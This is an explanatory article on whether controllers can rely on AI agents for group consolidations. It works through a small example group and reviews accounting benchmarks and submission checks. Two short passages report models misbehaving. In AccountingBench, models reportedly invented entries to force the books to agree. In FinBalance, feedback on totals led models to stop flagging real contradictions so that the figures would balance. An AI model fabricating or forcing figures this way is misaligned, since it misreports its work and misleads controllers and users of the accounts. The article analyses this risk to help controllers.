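# Can finance controllers rely on group consolidations prepared by AI, and how should they be checked?

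## How is a group consolidation prepared, and what would relying on AI for it mean?

A group is a parent company and the companies it controls, its subsidiaries. Each company keeps its own books, but shareholders and lenders want to see how the whole group is doing, so the parent publishes one set of accounts that treats the group as a single business. Producing these accounts is called consolidation. Much of the work is adding the companies' figures together, and the harder part is removing the effects of transactions between them. When one subsidiary sells goods to another, the group hasn't sold anything to an outside customer, so accountants must remove the sale, any unpaid invoice and any profit on goods still in a group warehouse from the total.

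The controller, the finance manager responsible for the accounting records, answers for the reported group figures. Consolidation software has long done much of the arithmetic. AI agents are newer. An agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, uses software tools and produces or posts work with limited human direction. Software vendors are now building agents into the accounting systems that companies already use, as the accounting firm KPMG describes in *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026). In principle, an agent could collect the figures, reconcile the differences between companies and draft the group accounts.

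Most countries outside the United States use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The main one for consolidation is *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), or IFRS 10. US companies follow the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC). The two sets of standards largely agree on the steps below.

### A small group with fixed numbers

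Parent P reports in euros and has three subsidiaries. All amounts are in millions of euros and ignore tax.

| Company | P owns | Revenue | Profit | Particulars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 40 | 4 | Parent |
| A | 100% | 60 | 6 | Sells goods to B |
| B | 80% | 50 | 5 | Keeps its books in dollars; figures shown after translation |
| C | 100% | 5 | 1 | Bought during the year; figures from the purchase date only |

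During the year A sold B goods for 10 that had cost A 6. B has sold three quarters of them to outside customers. At the year end A's books show 3.0 due from B, but B's books show only 2.8 owed to A. The difference is a shipment worth 0.2 that is still in transit. A recorded the sale when the goods left, and B will record the purchase when they arrive. The shipment is part of the 10 and of the unsold quarter. There are no other dealings inside the group.

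### From four submissions to one set of accounts

Each company first sends head office a submission, which is a set of period-end figures and supporting data. Its core is a trial balance, a list of all the company's account balances in which total debits must equal total credits. A consolidation needs more than this list. B's trial balance shows the value of B's stock but not how much of it came from A, and B may well not know what A paid for the goods. So the submission must also include the amounts owed to and by each other group company, and somebody has to supply A's margin.

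Every company the parent controls must submit figures for the consolidation. Under IFRS 10, an investor controls a company if it has power over it, is exposed to its variable returns, and can use that power to affect those returns. A majority of the votes usually gives control, but a contract can give it without any shareholding, so a share register may not show every company that must submit. The standard also requires uniform accounting policies and a common reporting date. If a subsidiary cannot practicably produce figures for the parent's reporting date, it may use a date up to three months apart, and the parent adjusts for significant events in between.

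The date the parent gained control of C also matters, because a subsidiary's income counts only from that day. The US rule, ASC 810-10-45-4, which Deloitte's *6.1 Overview* reproduces, is the same. If C's staff sent twelve months of figures out of habit, the trial balance would still balance, but the group's revenue would be too high.

Head office then maps each local account to a common chart of accounts, the group's standard list of account codes. C is new to the group and will have its own codes, so someone must decide whether its "freight" account belongs in cost of sales or distribution costs. Deloitte's *From potential to practice* lists complex manual mapping and scattered source systems among the usual bottlenecks in reporting. A wrong mapping is easy to miss because debits still equal credits and profit is often unchanged.

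The next step is currency translation. Under IAS 21, the IASB's standard on exchange rates, companies translate assets and liabilities at the closing rate (the rate on the balance-sheet date), and income and expenses at the rates on the transaction dates. Companies often use an average rate for income and expenses, which is acceptable unless rates swing widely. The US rules, which Deloitte explains in *5.2 Translation Process*, work in the same way. Applying two or more rates to one set of books creates a translation difference in equity.

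The translation difference can be surprisingly large. In one of Deloitte's examples, the euro is worth $1.10 at the start of the year, $1.25 on average and $1.30 at the end. If a subsidiary with opening net assets of €10 million and a profit of €1 million reported to an American parent at those rates, its opening net assets would translate to $11.0 million and its profit to $1.25 million, a total of $12.25 million. Its closing net assets of €11 million would translate to $14.3 million. The $2.05 million gap is the translation difference, and it belongs in other comprehensive income, a part of the accounts that holds certain gains and losses outside profit. Including it in profit by mistake would raise reported profit from $1.25 million to $3.3 million, and the balance sheet would still balance.

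One currency effect does stay in profit. If A invoices B in euros and the exchange rate moves before B pays, B's dollar books show a gain or loss. Consolidation removes the debt but not that gain or loss, because the group bore the currency risk. B's profit of 5 already includes it.

Now the companies must agree their intercompany balances, the amounts they owe one another. A's books show that B owes it 3.0, but B's books show 2.8. Once somebody has established that the missing 0.2 is goods in transit, the correction adds 0.2 to B's stock and 0.2 to B's debt to A, which doesn't change revenue or profit. But the entry depends on the explanation. If B had sent back a damaged delivery, the books could show the same gap of 0.2, and the group would have to record a loss on the goods.

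With the balances agreed, the eliminations follow, the entries that remove dealings between group companies. P's own balance sheet shows its shares in A, B and C, while the group's balance sheet shows the assets of those companies directly. Keeping both would count the same thing twice, so P's investment goes out against its share of their equity. The debt of 3.0 goes out against the claim of 3.0. The sale from A to B takes more care:

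- Revenue falls by 10, the whole price that A charged B.
- Cost of sales falls by 9. On these goods A's books show a cost of 6 and B's a cost of 7.5 (three quarters of 10), together 13.5. The group as a whole paid 6 for the goods and has sold three quarters of them, which makes 4.5.
- Stock falls by 1. B carries the unsold quarter at 2.5, but it cost the group only 1.5.

The 1.0 that comes off stock also comes off profit. It is unrealised profit, because A has booked it but no outside customer has yet paid for it. The full 1.0 is eliminated even though P owns only 80% of B. Under ASC 810-10-45-18, quoted by the accounting firm PwC in its guide to the US rules, outside shareholders make no difference to the amount, and IFRS 10 also requires elimination in full. When B sells the remaining goods next year, the 1.0 returns to group profit through a lower cost of sales, so whoever prepares that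 consolidation has to know what last year's contained.

| | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four companies | 155 | 16.0 |
| A's sale to B | −10 | – |
| Unrealised profit | – | −1.0 |
| **Group** | **145** | **15.0** |
| of which B's outside owners | | 1.0 |
| of which P's owners | | 14.0 |

The last two lines deal with the non-controlling interest, the share of a subsidiary's profit and equity that belongs to outside owners. They hold 20% of B, so they receive 20% of its profit of 5, which is 1.0. According to PwC, when a wholly owned company sells to a partly owned one, the parent's owners generally bear the entire elimination. B's outside owners therefore still receive 1.0, even though the unsold goods are in B's warehouse. If B had sold to A instead, US practice would allow either 1.0 or 0.8, the lower figure being what remains if the outside owners bear a fifth of the unrealised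 profit. PwC illustrates this choice with a 60% subsidiary that earned 100 and sold its parent goods carrying 40 of unrealised profit. The outside owners receive 40 under one method and 24 under the other. Deloitte notes that the US standard requires a split but does not prescribe how to make it, so an AI agent needs to know the group's policy to produce the right figure.

Review and sign-off come last. Reviewers compare the figures with last year's and the budget, ask about unexpected movements, clear any remaining differences and approve any late group-level adjustments before the controller signs.

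### Complete, accurate, and close enough

A consolidation is complete if it includes every controlled company, every account and every necessary adjustment. It is accurate if every amount in it is right and appears under the right heading and in the right period. These definitions adapt *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. *AS 1105* treats accounts as complete if they include all the transactions and accounts that they should. It has no separate definition of accuracy; the nearest is "valuation or allocation", the inclusion of each component at an appropriate amount.

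The two need separate tests because their errors can cancel out in profit. Suppose an agent leaves out C and also forgets to eliminate the unrealised profit. The first error lowers profit by 1.0 and the second raises it by 1.0, so the agent reports a group profit of 15.0, of which 1.0 belongs to B's outside owners. Both figures are correct. The errors show only in revenue, which is 140 instead of 145, and in the balance sheet, where C's assets are missing and B's stock is 1.0 too high. A controller who had worked out the right profit beforehand and compared only that number would have approved the consolidation.

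Materiality is the size above which an error could change the decisions of people who use the accounts. For the example group it is 0.75, using the conventional 5% of the profit of 15.0. In a 1999 staff bulletin, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted 5% as a first step but rejected exclusive reliance on it or any other numerical threshold. The underlying test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider the matter important (Federal Register, 1999).

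Companies do not treat 5% as a hard limit either. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson examined correspondence between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. Earnings were the most common benchmark, but in most cases managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. The SEC had questioned these companies, so the cases are weak evidence about errors in general. Still, they suggest that a controller should set the threshold before seeing the AI's output, so that the choice is not influenced by a wish to excuse a particular error.

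With a threshold of 0.75, forgetting the unrealised profit and leaving out C are both material errors, at 1.0 each. The 0.2 in transit is not material, although an unexplained difference of 0.2 may be what remains after two larger differences partly offset each other. The threshold can also miss errors that don't change profit. If an agent removed the unrealised profit but left A's sale of 10 in revenue and the matching 10 in cost of sales, profit would be exactly right but revenue would be almost 7% too high, which would matter to a lender who watches sales growth.

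### Three kinds of automation

"AI consolidation" can refer to quite different machinery, and the differences decide what a controller has to test.

The oldest kind of consolidation software follows fixed rules. It uses a table to map each local account to a group account, applies the exchange rates someone has entered, and eliminates balances coded to another group company. The same input always gives the same output. Mistakes come from the set-up, such as a stale rate or a missing code, and recur every month until someone corrects it. A controller can therefore learn a good deal about other cases of the same type by testing one, as long as nobody changes the rules.

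Statistical matching is used for items that do not match exactly. A program compares A's invoices with B's purchase records and scores each possible pair by amount, date, reference and wording, often after training on pairs that staff accepted in the past. It accepts pairs that score above a cut-off and leaves the rest for a person. The method is designed to tolerate some errors, and a lower cut-off means less manual work but more false matches, where items from different transactions are paired. A controller needs to know the error rate at the chosen cut-off on the group's own data.

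AI agents go further by choosing their own steps. KPMG describes an agent as a model with a memory and a set of tools, and an agentic workflow as one in which a central agent divides a larger job among specialised agents. In its purchasing example, one agent compares documents in different formats (a three-way match), others research the discrepancies and write to the supplier, and the central agent sends the resolved case for final approval.

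The 0.2 difference shows how the three methods differ. A fixed rule reports that 3.0 does not equal 2.8. A statistical matcher pairs off the other invoices and isolates the one for 0.2. An agent can open the delivery records, find that the goods left A's warehouse before the year end, draft the adjustment and write the explanation. This last stage is the main attraction of agents, because it is where people now spend their time. Wrong answers are also hardest to tell from right ones at this stage, because a language model can write an equally fluent note about goods in transit when the true cause is a returned delivery.

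KPMG also warns that in a chain of agents, one agent may accept another's faulty output because checking it is not part of its task. If all the agents run on the same model, a single flaw can affect every step. This is an analysis of risk, and KPMG gives no measurements of how often such failures happen. The concern is still reasonable for consolidations, because a mapping mistake passes through translation and elimination into the group figures, and those later steps are not designed to detect it.

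Actual products mix the three. Deloitte, which sells advice on such systems, describes close and consolidation software with automated matching and data validation, to which vendors have added generative AI that flags anomalies, recommends ways to resolve exceptions and drafts explanations of variances. It also cautions against blind trust and wants people to validate the final output, but doesn't say how much validation is enough. A controller who hears that "the AI" did the eliminations should therefore ask which part of the software did them. The existing tests of the old elimination routine are still some evidence that the eliminations are right if the agent merely started that routine, but very little if the agent wrote the entries itself.

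### What reliance means

Relying on an AI agent's consolidation here means accepting it without redoing the work, because tested controls make a material error unlikely. A controller who recomputes every elimination each month isn't relying on the agent, even if its draft is useful. Neither is one who skims the result and signs it, because no tested controls support that decision.

The definition draws on auditing. Under AS 1105, an auditor who wants to use information the company produced must either test its accuracy and completeness or test the controls over them, and must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. The rule does not bind controllers, but they face the same choice. Testing the output means recalculating it or independently repeating the procedure, and this work recurs at every close (the period-end routine of finalising the books). Testing the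 controls takes more work at the outset and saves work later only if the controls keep working.

Even auditors find this difficult. The PCAOB staff paper *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that in both the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17% of the comment forms that inspectors sent to audit firms concerned insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of such data and reports, or of the controls over them. A comment form is an initial notice of a deficiency, so the figure is not a failure rate for audits. The staff also repeat that a control that uses a system-generated report is only as good as the controls over that report. This applies directly to AI output. If a manager reviews the group's results each month on a dashboard that the agent fills, any errors the agent made will be in the figures the manager reviews.

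Relying on an agent alone therefore exposes a controller to all of its errors, while relying on it together with its controls exposes the controller only to the errors that the controls miss. If the agent makes a material error in a fraction *p* of closes, and the controls catch a fraction *d* of those errors, then a fraction *p* × (1 − *d*) of closes ends up materially wrong. To use invented numbers, if the agent fails in one close out of ten and the controls catch nine failures out of ten, one close in a hundred would be materially wrong. A controller might reasonably accept that combination but refuse to rely on the agent alone.

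The formula is reliable only if *d* is accurate for the errors this particular agent makes. Suppose a check compares the submissions received with the same list of group companies that the agent uses. If nobody added C to the list after the purchase, the check will never catch that omission, however well it catches other errors.

Some of the controls may also lie outside the controller's reach. KPMG expects companies to have limited ability to rely on a vendor's controls for the reliability of AI output, and doubts that the usual assurance report on a service provider (a SOC 1 report) covers every risk specific to agents. The group then has to catch more errors through its own checks, which have an advantage when a vendor replaces the model. The agent's past record becomes much less useful for predicting how it will handle the next close, but a fixed calculation that removes 1.0 of unrealised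 profit works exactly as it did the month before.

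## How accurate have AI systems been at reconciling and closing accounts?

How often an agent gets a close wrong depends partly on how much of the close it does, and vendors now propose agents for almost all of it. SAP, whose accounting software many large groups use, is one example. Three of its employees, Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, list 200 business agents, 69 of them for finance. The list is a research version of use cases that SAP collected, so it doesn't show what customers can already buy. These entries come closest to a group close:

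| Agent | Task | Performance claim |
|---|---|---|
| Journal entry | Draft recurring entries, accruals and adjustments | 70% faster |
| Clearing | Pair payments, invoices and credit notes | 80% less manual matching |
| Smart clearing | Pair incoming payments with open invoices | Over 95% paired automatically |
| Error resolution | Find the cause of a posting error and propose a fix | 90% faster |
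| Account review | Check that ledger balances are complete and accurate | None |
| Intercompany | Match invoices between group companies and propose corrections | No manual reconciliation |
| Consolidation | Translate currencies and write eliminations | None |

In the example group, the intercompany agent would investigate the 0.2 difference between A and B, and the consolidation agent would translate B's accounts and make the eliminations.

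The claims in the last column are the vendor's, and the list gives no measurements to support them. Most concern speed or effort. Even the 95% figure is only the share of payments that the agent matched to an invoice, whether or not the match was correct.

The SAP experiment did not test the accounting either. Dhanyamraju and colleagues were studying whether a central agent could find and call the right specialist agents, so they used a language model to simulate all 200 specialists and return prepared answers. In one scenario, the central agent starts a month-end close and 25 seconds later receives a message that the auditors want revenue recognised differently. It should then call the consolidation agent again, but that agent returns a prepared answer without consolidating any accounts.

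In some scenarios, a specialist agent's first reply was deliberately incomplete, and the central agent had to notice and ask again. With 200 agents to choose from, the final answers contained 59% of the expected content under one method of coordination and 32% under the other. The margins of error are almost 30 percentage points either way, so this is weak evidence that one method is better. Still, neither result suggests that a central agent would reliably notice an incomplete submission during a close.

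Other vendors do publish accuracy figures. Digits, which sells accounting software, claims 97.8% accuracy for its own model and 87% for the best general-purpose alternative it tried. Digits ran the test itself and has a commercial interest in the result, so independent tests deserve more weight.

### From documents to a balance sheet

The most informative of these is *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tested six language models on 710 synthetic accounting records. Each record covers one fictional business for a month, a quarter or a year. The model receives the opening trial balance, a list of permitted accounts, and a bundle of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents, some of them irrelevant. It must write the journal entries, cite the documents that support each one, and report the closing balance sheet. A fixed program generated the records from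 rules that people wrote, so the researchers know the right answer to the cent.

Of the 710 records, 480 are clean and 230 each contain a planted contradiction, with ten examples of each of 23 kinds. For example, an invoice's lines may not add up to its total, or a transfer may leave one bank account and arrive in the next as a different amount. For these records, the model should report the contradiction, name its kind and decline to produce a balance sheet. A certified accountant reviewed a sample of 143 records that included every kind of contradiction and rejected none.

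The table shows the results on the clean records.

| Model | Reported balance sheet right | Replayed balance sheet right | Gap in points | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 0 | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 4 | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 31 | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 41 | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 26 | 53% |
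| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 29 | 94% |

Even the best model got fewer than half of the balance sheets right. But every section must match to within 0.01, so a balance sheet that is off by one dollar fails, just like one that is off by a million. A controller with a materiality threshold would accept some of the failures, but the scores don't show how many.

The replayed figures come from a second calculation, in which a fixed program posts the model's journal entries to the opening balances and works out the resulting balance sheet. Suppose an agent wrote every elimination for the example group correctly but reported a group profit of 16.0. Replaying its entries would give 15.0. The accounting would be right, and the agent's only mistake would be in adding up or copying the figures.

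For four of the six models, replaying the model's entries produced the right balance sheet 26 to 41 percentage points more often than the model reported it. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet about seven times as often as DeepSeek Chat reported it. This is good news for a controller, because ordinary software can do the adding up. But a replay cannot repair wrong or missing entries, and even after replay the best score was only 54.8%.

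GPT-5 has no gap because the balance sheets it reported generally agreed with its own entries. When it failed, the entries were usually wrong. Grok-4.3 has a small gap even though it wrote only 40% of the expected entries, because its balance sheets agreed fairly well with that incomplete set. Tumpati and colleagues do not establish why GPT-5 was more consistent. It was the only one of the six models they ran with reasoning switched on, a mode in which the model works through a problem before answering, and this may explain the difference. If so, the gap depends on the setting as much as on the model, and a controller should find out which setting a product uses.

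### Right amounts, wrong evidence

An entry also needs to cite the right supporting documents. The most detailed check of this covered Gemini 3 Flash on the sample of 143 records. Of its entries with the correct accounts and amount, 52% cited the wrong documents. Only 5% of its answers were right in every respect, including the citations.

Removing the irrelevant documents reduced the rate of wrong references by 26.4 points, while firmer instructions about citations reduced it by just 1.4 points. The model evidently had trouble choosing between similar documents.

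A wrong citation leaves the accounts unchanged, so a replay won't find it. Suppose an agent correctly adds 0.2 to B's stock for the goods in transit but cites the delivery note for an earlier shipment. The group's balance sheet is right, but the note is evidence for a different transaction, and a reviewer who doesn't open it will believe that it supports the adjustment. If half of the agent's references were wrong, searching for the right documents would also use up much of the time saved.

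On the 480 clean records, Gemini also left out 1,033 entries, added 584 that did not belong, used the wrong amount in 202 and used the wrong account in 85. Omissions were about five times as common as wrong amounts, which suggests that checking for missing entries deserves at least as much effort as checking the numbers an agent produced.

Accuracy also fell steeply with difficulty. The easiest records have about 8 to 12 documents and simple postings, while the hardest have 25 to 35 and combine several advanced topics, such as leases, deferred tax and foreign currency. Tumpati and colleagues report that Gemini's share of correct balance sheets fell from 95% on the easiest level to 2% on the hardest, though elsewhere in the paper they give 88% and 0%. Each of the five levels has the same number of records, and Gemini's overall score was 23.5%, so its average on the three middle levels must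 have been below 10%. Most of the fall therefore came right after the easiest level. Seeing an agent close C's simple books without an error tells a controller very little about how it would handle B.

The models did especially badly on records with foreign-currency invoices or payments. The replayed balance sheet was right 8% of the time for Gemini and GPT-5 and never for the other four. There are few such records, and they involve a single company's currency transactions rather than the translation of a whole subsidiary. But a model that cannot book the exchange loss on one invoice is unlikely to keep that loss separate from a translation difference.

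### The side effect of feedback

The models did better at spotting contradictions. Across all six, they recognised that something was wrong in 80% of the attempts on contradictory records, and named the right kind of contradiction in 72%. They identified 98% of bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed transactions and 97% of bank transfers whose two sides disagreed, but only 23% of unsupported claims for recoverable tax. The mismatched transfers resemble the 3.0 and 2.8 in the example group, so noticing such a difference may be fairly easy for a model given both sides, though explaining it may be harder.

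Tumpati and colleagues then tried to close the gap between reported and replayed balance sheets. Their program compared the two and told the model the difference for each section, for example that it had reported current assets of 48,500 but its entries implied 51,300. The program did not reveal the right answer, and the model had one chance to revise.

The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested in this way, but the models became worse at identifying real contradictions. The share of contradictions they identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This part of the experiment had only 23 contradictory records, one of each kind, so the falls correspond to net losses of three, four and twelve records. Gemini's fall was not statistically significant, but after a second round of feedback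 it grew to 21.7 points, or five records, which was significant.

The researchers' explanation is that the feedback drew attention to the wrong problem. When a model missed a contradiction in the documents, the next message it received was about totals that did not agree. The model then tried to make the totals agree when it should have gone back to the documents.

The same could easily happen with intercompany balances. If the software shows the agent only that A and B still differ by 0.2, the agent can book goods in transit and make every total agree, even if the true cause is a returned delivery. A sensible precaution, though the experiment didn't test it, is to have the agent list all contradictions in the source documents before it sees any feedback on totals, and to keep that list for the reviewer.

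Feedback is still useful when the entries are right but the reported balance sheet is wrong, which is the problem it was designed to solve. Gemini made this error on 45 records, and one round of feedback corrected 38 of them. Generating three new answers and having a program choose the most consistent one corrected only 13.

### From one period to a year

FinBalance always gives the model a correct opening trial balance. In a real close, the opening balances come from the previous close, so an agent that made a mistake in March will start April with that error in its opening balances.

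Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes an older test of this problem, AccountingBench. In July 2025 the New York research team Penrose had several models close a real business's books month by month, using one year of its finances. The strongest models stayed close to a human accountant's figures in the early months but drifted more than 15% away later in the year. Some reportedly also invented entries to force the books to agree, which would be a more extreme form of what happened in the feedback experiment.

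That test covered only one company, and the models in it are now more than a year old, so the 15% is a poor guide to current performance. The way the errors built up is still relevant. Those models did worst once errors had accumulated, and a one-month trial that starts from balances an accountant has already cleaned doesn't test for that.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models in FinBalance are no longer the strongest available. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent ones. The test comes from Mercor, which recruits experts to evaluate AI, and the finance software company Ramp. It has 160 tasks set at month end in ten fictional companies. Accountants wrote and solved every task and divided the expected answer into separate criteria, about 14 per task. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 97% of the criteria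 in a sample.

Claude Fable 5 did best overall, meeting 56.4% of the criteria, and it met 59.4% on reconciliations alone. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95% of tasks. Each model tried each task eight times, but on 58% of the tasks no model ever produced a fully correct answer. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks right on all eight attempts.

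The last figure is the most relevant to a monthly close, which has to be right every time. It probably understates what agents can do on typical work, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. The scores also depend on how much the user spends on computing. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% with $50. A vendor's demonstration on a generous budget is therefore almost worthless as evidence of how the agent will perform on a small one.

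One example shows that two ledgers can agree even when both contain the same error. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check whether a fictional law firm had properly recorded costs that it paid on behalf of clients and expected to recover. It compared the ledger of client costs with the general ledger, found a balance of zero in both, and reported that they agreed. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees, which were absent from both balances because the firm had booked them as an expense instead of an asset.

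This can happen between group companies too. If neither A nor B records a sale, both show a balance of zero, and a matching agent has nothing to investigate.

The failures in APEX-Accounting also suggest that better tools alone will not prevent such errors. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models and found that reasoning errors were the main cause in 59% to 79% of them, depending on the model. None was caused mainly by a failure to use a tool. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong basis or dropped a correct result. A software environment that imitated a real accounting product raised the average score by only 1.2 points.

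Neither FinBalance nor APEX-Accounting included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 406 office tasks from simulated organisations. A model passes a task only if it meets every required criterion. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of all tasks and 88.1% of finance tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came third in APEX-Accounting, passed 33.5% and 34.3%. If accounting performance has improved as much, the APEX-Accounting scores would already be well out of date.

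It is very uncertain whether these results apply to month-end closes, because the tasks were general professional ones. The newest models also differ a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 49.3% of the finance tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed only 63.8% of those in assurance, the field closest to checking accounts. Wei and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra missed at least one critical requirement in 20.8% of the tasks. The results give controllers a good reason to repeat old tests with a new model, but they don't measure the error rate for a close.

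The accounting software company DualEntry has tested newer models more often, but its results need some caution. IT Brief UK notes that the company develops its own AI-based business system, so it benefits if general-purpose models look unreliable on their own. Its test covers 101 workflows, which Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* describes as ranging from classifying transactions to bank reconciliation and month-end close. The best model scored 77.3% in the run that article covers. In a later run, reported in DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* (2026), the best model failed about one task in six.

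The rankings are not very stable. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% in DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* and 80.2% in the run where Grok scored highest. A released model shouldn't improve by more than 40 points between two tests, so most of the difference probably comes from the instructions, settings or grading. Small leads also mean little, since two points is only about two of the 101 workflows.

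The differences in scores between types of work are more useful, because they come from one model in one run. In DualEntry's *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92% on both classifying transactions and writing journal entries, but 50% on month-end close. FinBalance shows a similar pattern, with models handling simple postings well but doing badly when many postings had to fit together.

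### No test of a whole group

None of these accounting tests covers a consolidation of several companies. FinBalance and AccountingBench deal with one business at a time. Benchek and colleagues explicitly exclude consolidation, multi-company work and multi-currency work. The consolidation agent in the SAP experiment is only simulated. No public test of AI on a full group consolidation appears to exist, so nobody can give a well-founded error rate for eliminations, non-controlling interests or the currency translation of a subsidiary's accounts.

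A consolidation may be easier than the work in these tests in some ways, because it starts from trial balances, which are far tidier than a pile of invoices, and established software can do most of the arithmetic. But it also needs information that no trial balance contains, such as the date of C's purchase and the group's policy for outside owners. The evidence from single companies suggests that agents will do better at the arithmetic, especially with software, than at finding and applying such information.

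An agent also has more chances to make an error when it consolidates a group. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making an error in each company's figures, and the errors are independent. The chance that the figures for all 50 companies in a group are free of error is 0.99^50, or about 61%, which leaves about a 39% chance of at least one error. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Companies | 0.1% error rate per company | 1% | 5% |
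|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 19% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the chance of any error in a 50-company group below 5%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in a thousand per company. The example group has only four companies, but it closes twelve times a year, which makes 48 sets of figures. At a 1% error rate per set, the chance of at least one error during the year is 38%.

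Errors are often not independent, particularly if one agent prepares every company's figures. Suppose the only possible error is a wrong mapping rule that applies to all 50 companies, and the agent has a 1% chance of adopting it. The chance of any error in a given close is then 1%, compared with 39% if each company had an independent 1% chance of error. When the shared error happens, all 50 companies are wrong. The expected number of wrong companies is 0.5 in both cases, but the shared error is much more likely to be material.

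Most individual errors will be too small to matter, and some will offset each other. Others reverse on their own. If B books a December invoice in January, its costs are too low in December and too high in January, but the balance sheet is right again by the end of January. The dangerous errors go in the same direction each time and stay in the books. If an agent adds 0.1 too much to B's stock every month, each month's error is far below the group's threshold of 0.75, but after eight months the stock and the year-to-date profit are both 0.8 too high.

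## How can a controller tell that every company's submission is complete and accurate?

Errors that build up over several months often start in the figures that a company sends to head office. A controller can't inspect every ledger in the group, so controllers usually run a fixed series of checks that compare each submission with other records. Ordinary software can run most of these checks. The value of a check depends mainly on where those other records come from. If an agent compares a submission only with data that arrived alongside it, anything that never arrived will be missing from both.

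### Has every company submitted?

First, software compares the list of submissions with the legal register of group companies, which the legal department usually keeps. The register should show each company's registration number, P's ownership share, and the dates on which control began and ended.

Suppose the agent never receives C's submission and consolidates the other three companies. Their trial balances all balance. C had no dealings with the other companies, so the only intercompany difference is still the known 0.2 between A and B. But group revenue is 140 instead of 145, and profit is 14.0 instead of 15.0. The group's balance sheet still balances, but it includes P's shares in C because the agent has no equity of C to eliminate them against.

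Consolidation software may not flag a missing submission. Oracle's *Overview of Check Rules* explains that administrators can assign a list of companies to the check report, which then covers every company on the list. Without a list, the report covers only the companies whose data reached the system. In the example, it would cover P, A and B and show that all three had passed.

Even after C is added to the list, it could pass many of the checks without submitting any data, because many rules test whether a difference is zero and a company with no data has no differences. In *Confirmation rules check*, a post on the user forum of OneStream, another maker of consolidation software, OS_Love reported that the rules still showed green when nobody had loaded the data. This is one user's report from about three years ago, but the arithmetic is the same in any product. SAP's *Configuring Data Validation*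 describes a setting called "Process No Data As", which decides whether a rule that finds no data produces an error. It should produce an error for every company on the register, and a dormant company should submit zeros.

The accounts of the British public sector show how useful an outside list can be. For its *Whole of Government Accounts 2024–25* (2026), HM Treasury requested 662 returns and received 517, so it knew that 145 were missing and which bodies had not sent them. It estimated that the accounts lacked 4.1% of assets, 1.0% of liabilities, 2.9% of income and 3.6% of expenditure. These shares are much smaller than the share of returns that were missing, which was more than a fifth, so the number of missing submissions is a poor guide to the size of a gap.

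Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* reports that the Treasury estimates a missing body's figures from its previous submission, a method that becomes less precise each year the body fails to report. This method would not work for C, because C has never submitted anything to the group.

A return can pass the register check and still be incomplete. For example, the figures available for train operating companies leave out or understate some leases and pensions, and HM Treasury estimates that this lowers reported assets by about £13.5 billion.

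An AI agent may not notice a missing company on its own, since language models can miss omissions even when asked to find them. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a document and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71 on a 100-point score that penalises both missed lines and false reports. The strongest models scored about 96 on lists of numbers, but no model scored above 40 on changes to computer code. Marking where each line was missing improved scores by 35.7% on average.

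These models are more than a year old, and a list of four companies is more like the number lists than the code. An agent that has the register would probably notice that C is missing, especially if the table had an empty row for C. But unlike the models in this test, an agent that has only three submissions has no complete original to compare them with, and a better model would not change that.

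The register can also be wrong, for example if the legal department adds C late or misses a company that P controls by contract. P's ledger provides some protection, because it contains the payment for C and the investment in it. Every investment in a subsidiary should have a matching submission, and the account that holds these investments should be zero after the eliminations. Either test would have caught the omission of C, unless somebody had recorded the shares as an ordinary financial investment.

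### Do debits equal credits?

The next check uses only the submission itself. In SAP's software, a validation rule compares the results of two formulas. One formula might add up all the assets and the other all the liabilities and equity, and the rule requires the two totals to be equal. Another standard rule requires the profit in the income statement to equal the profit for the year in the balance sheet.

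Each rule also has a tolerance, which is the largest difference it allows, and a control level. If a rule at the "error" level fails, nobody can lock that step of the close, but work can continue after a failed "warning". A rule that must hold should therefore be set to "error", particularly if an agent has been told to finish the close.

These rules catch one-sided entries and damaged files, but they are much weaker against the mistakes that language models tend to make. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on 118 real crypto-asset transactions, and the models' entries generally balanced. However, a balanced entry can still have the wrong amounts. When the researchers replaced every amount in correct entries with 999.99, the entries still balanced because both sides were equally wrong.

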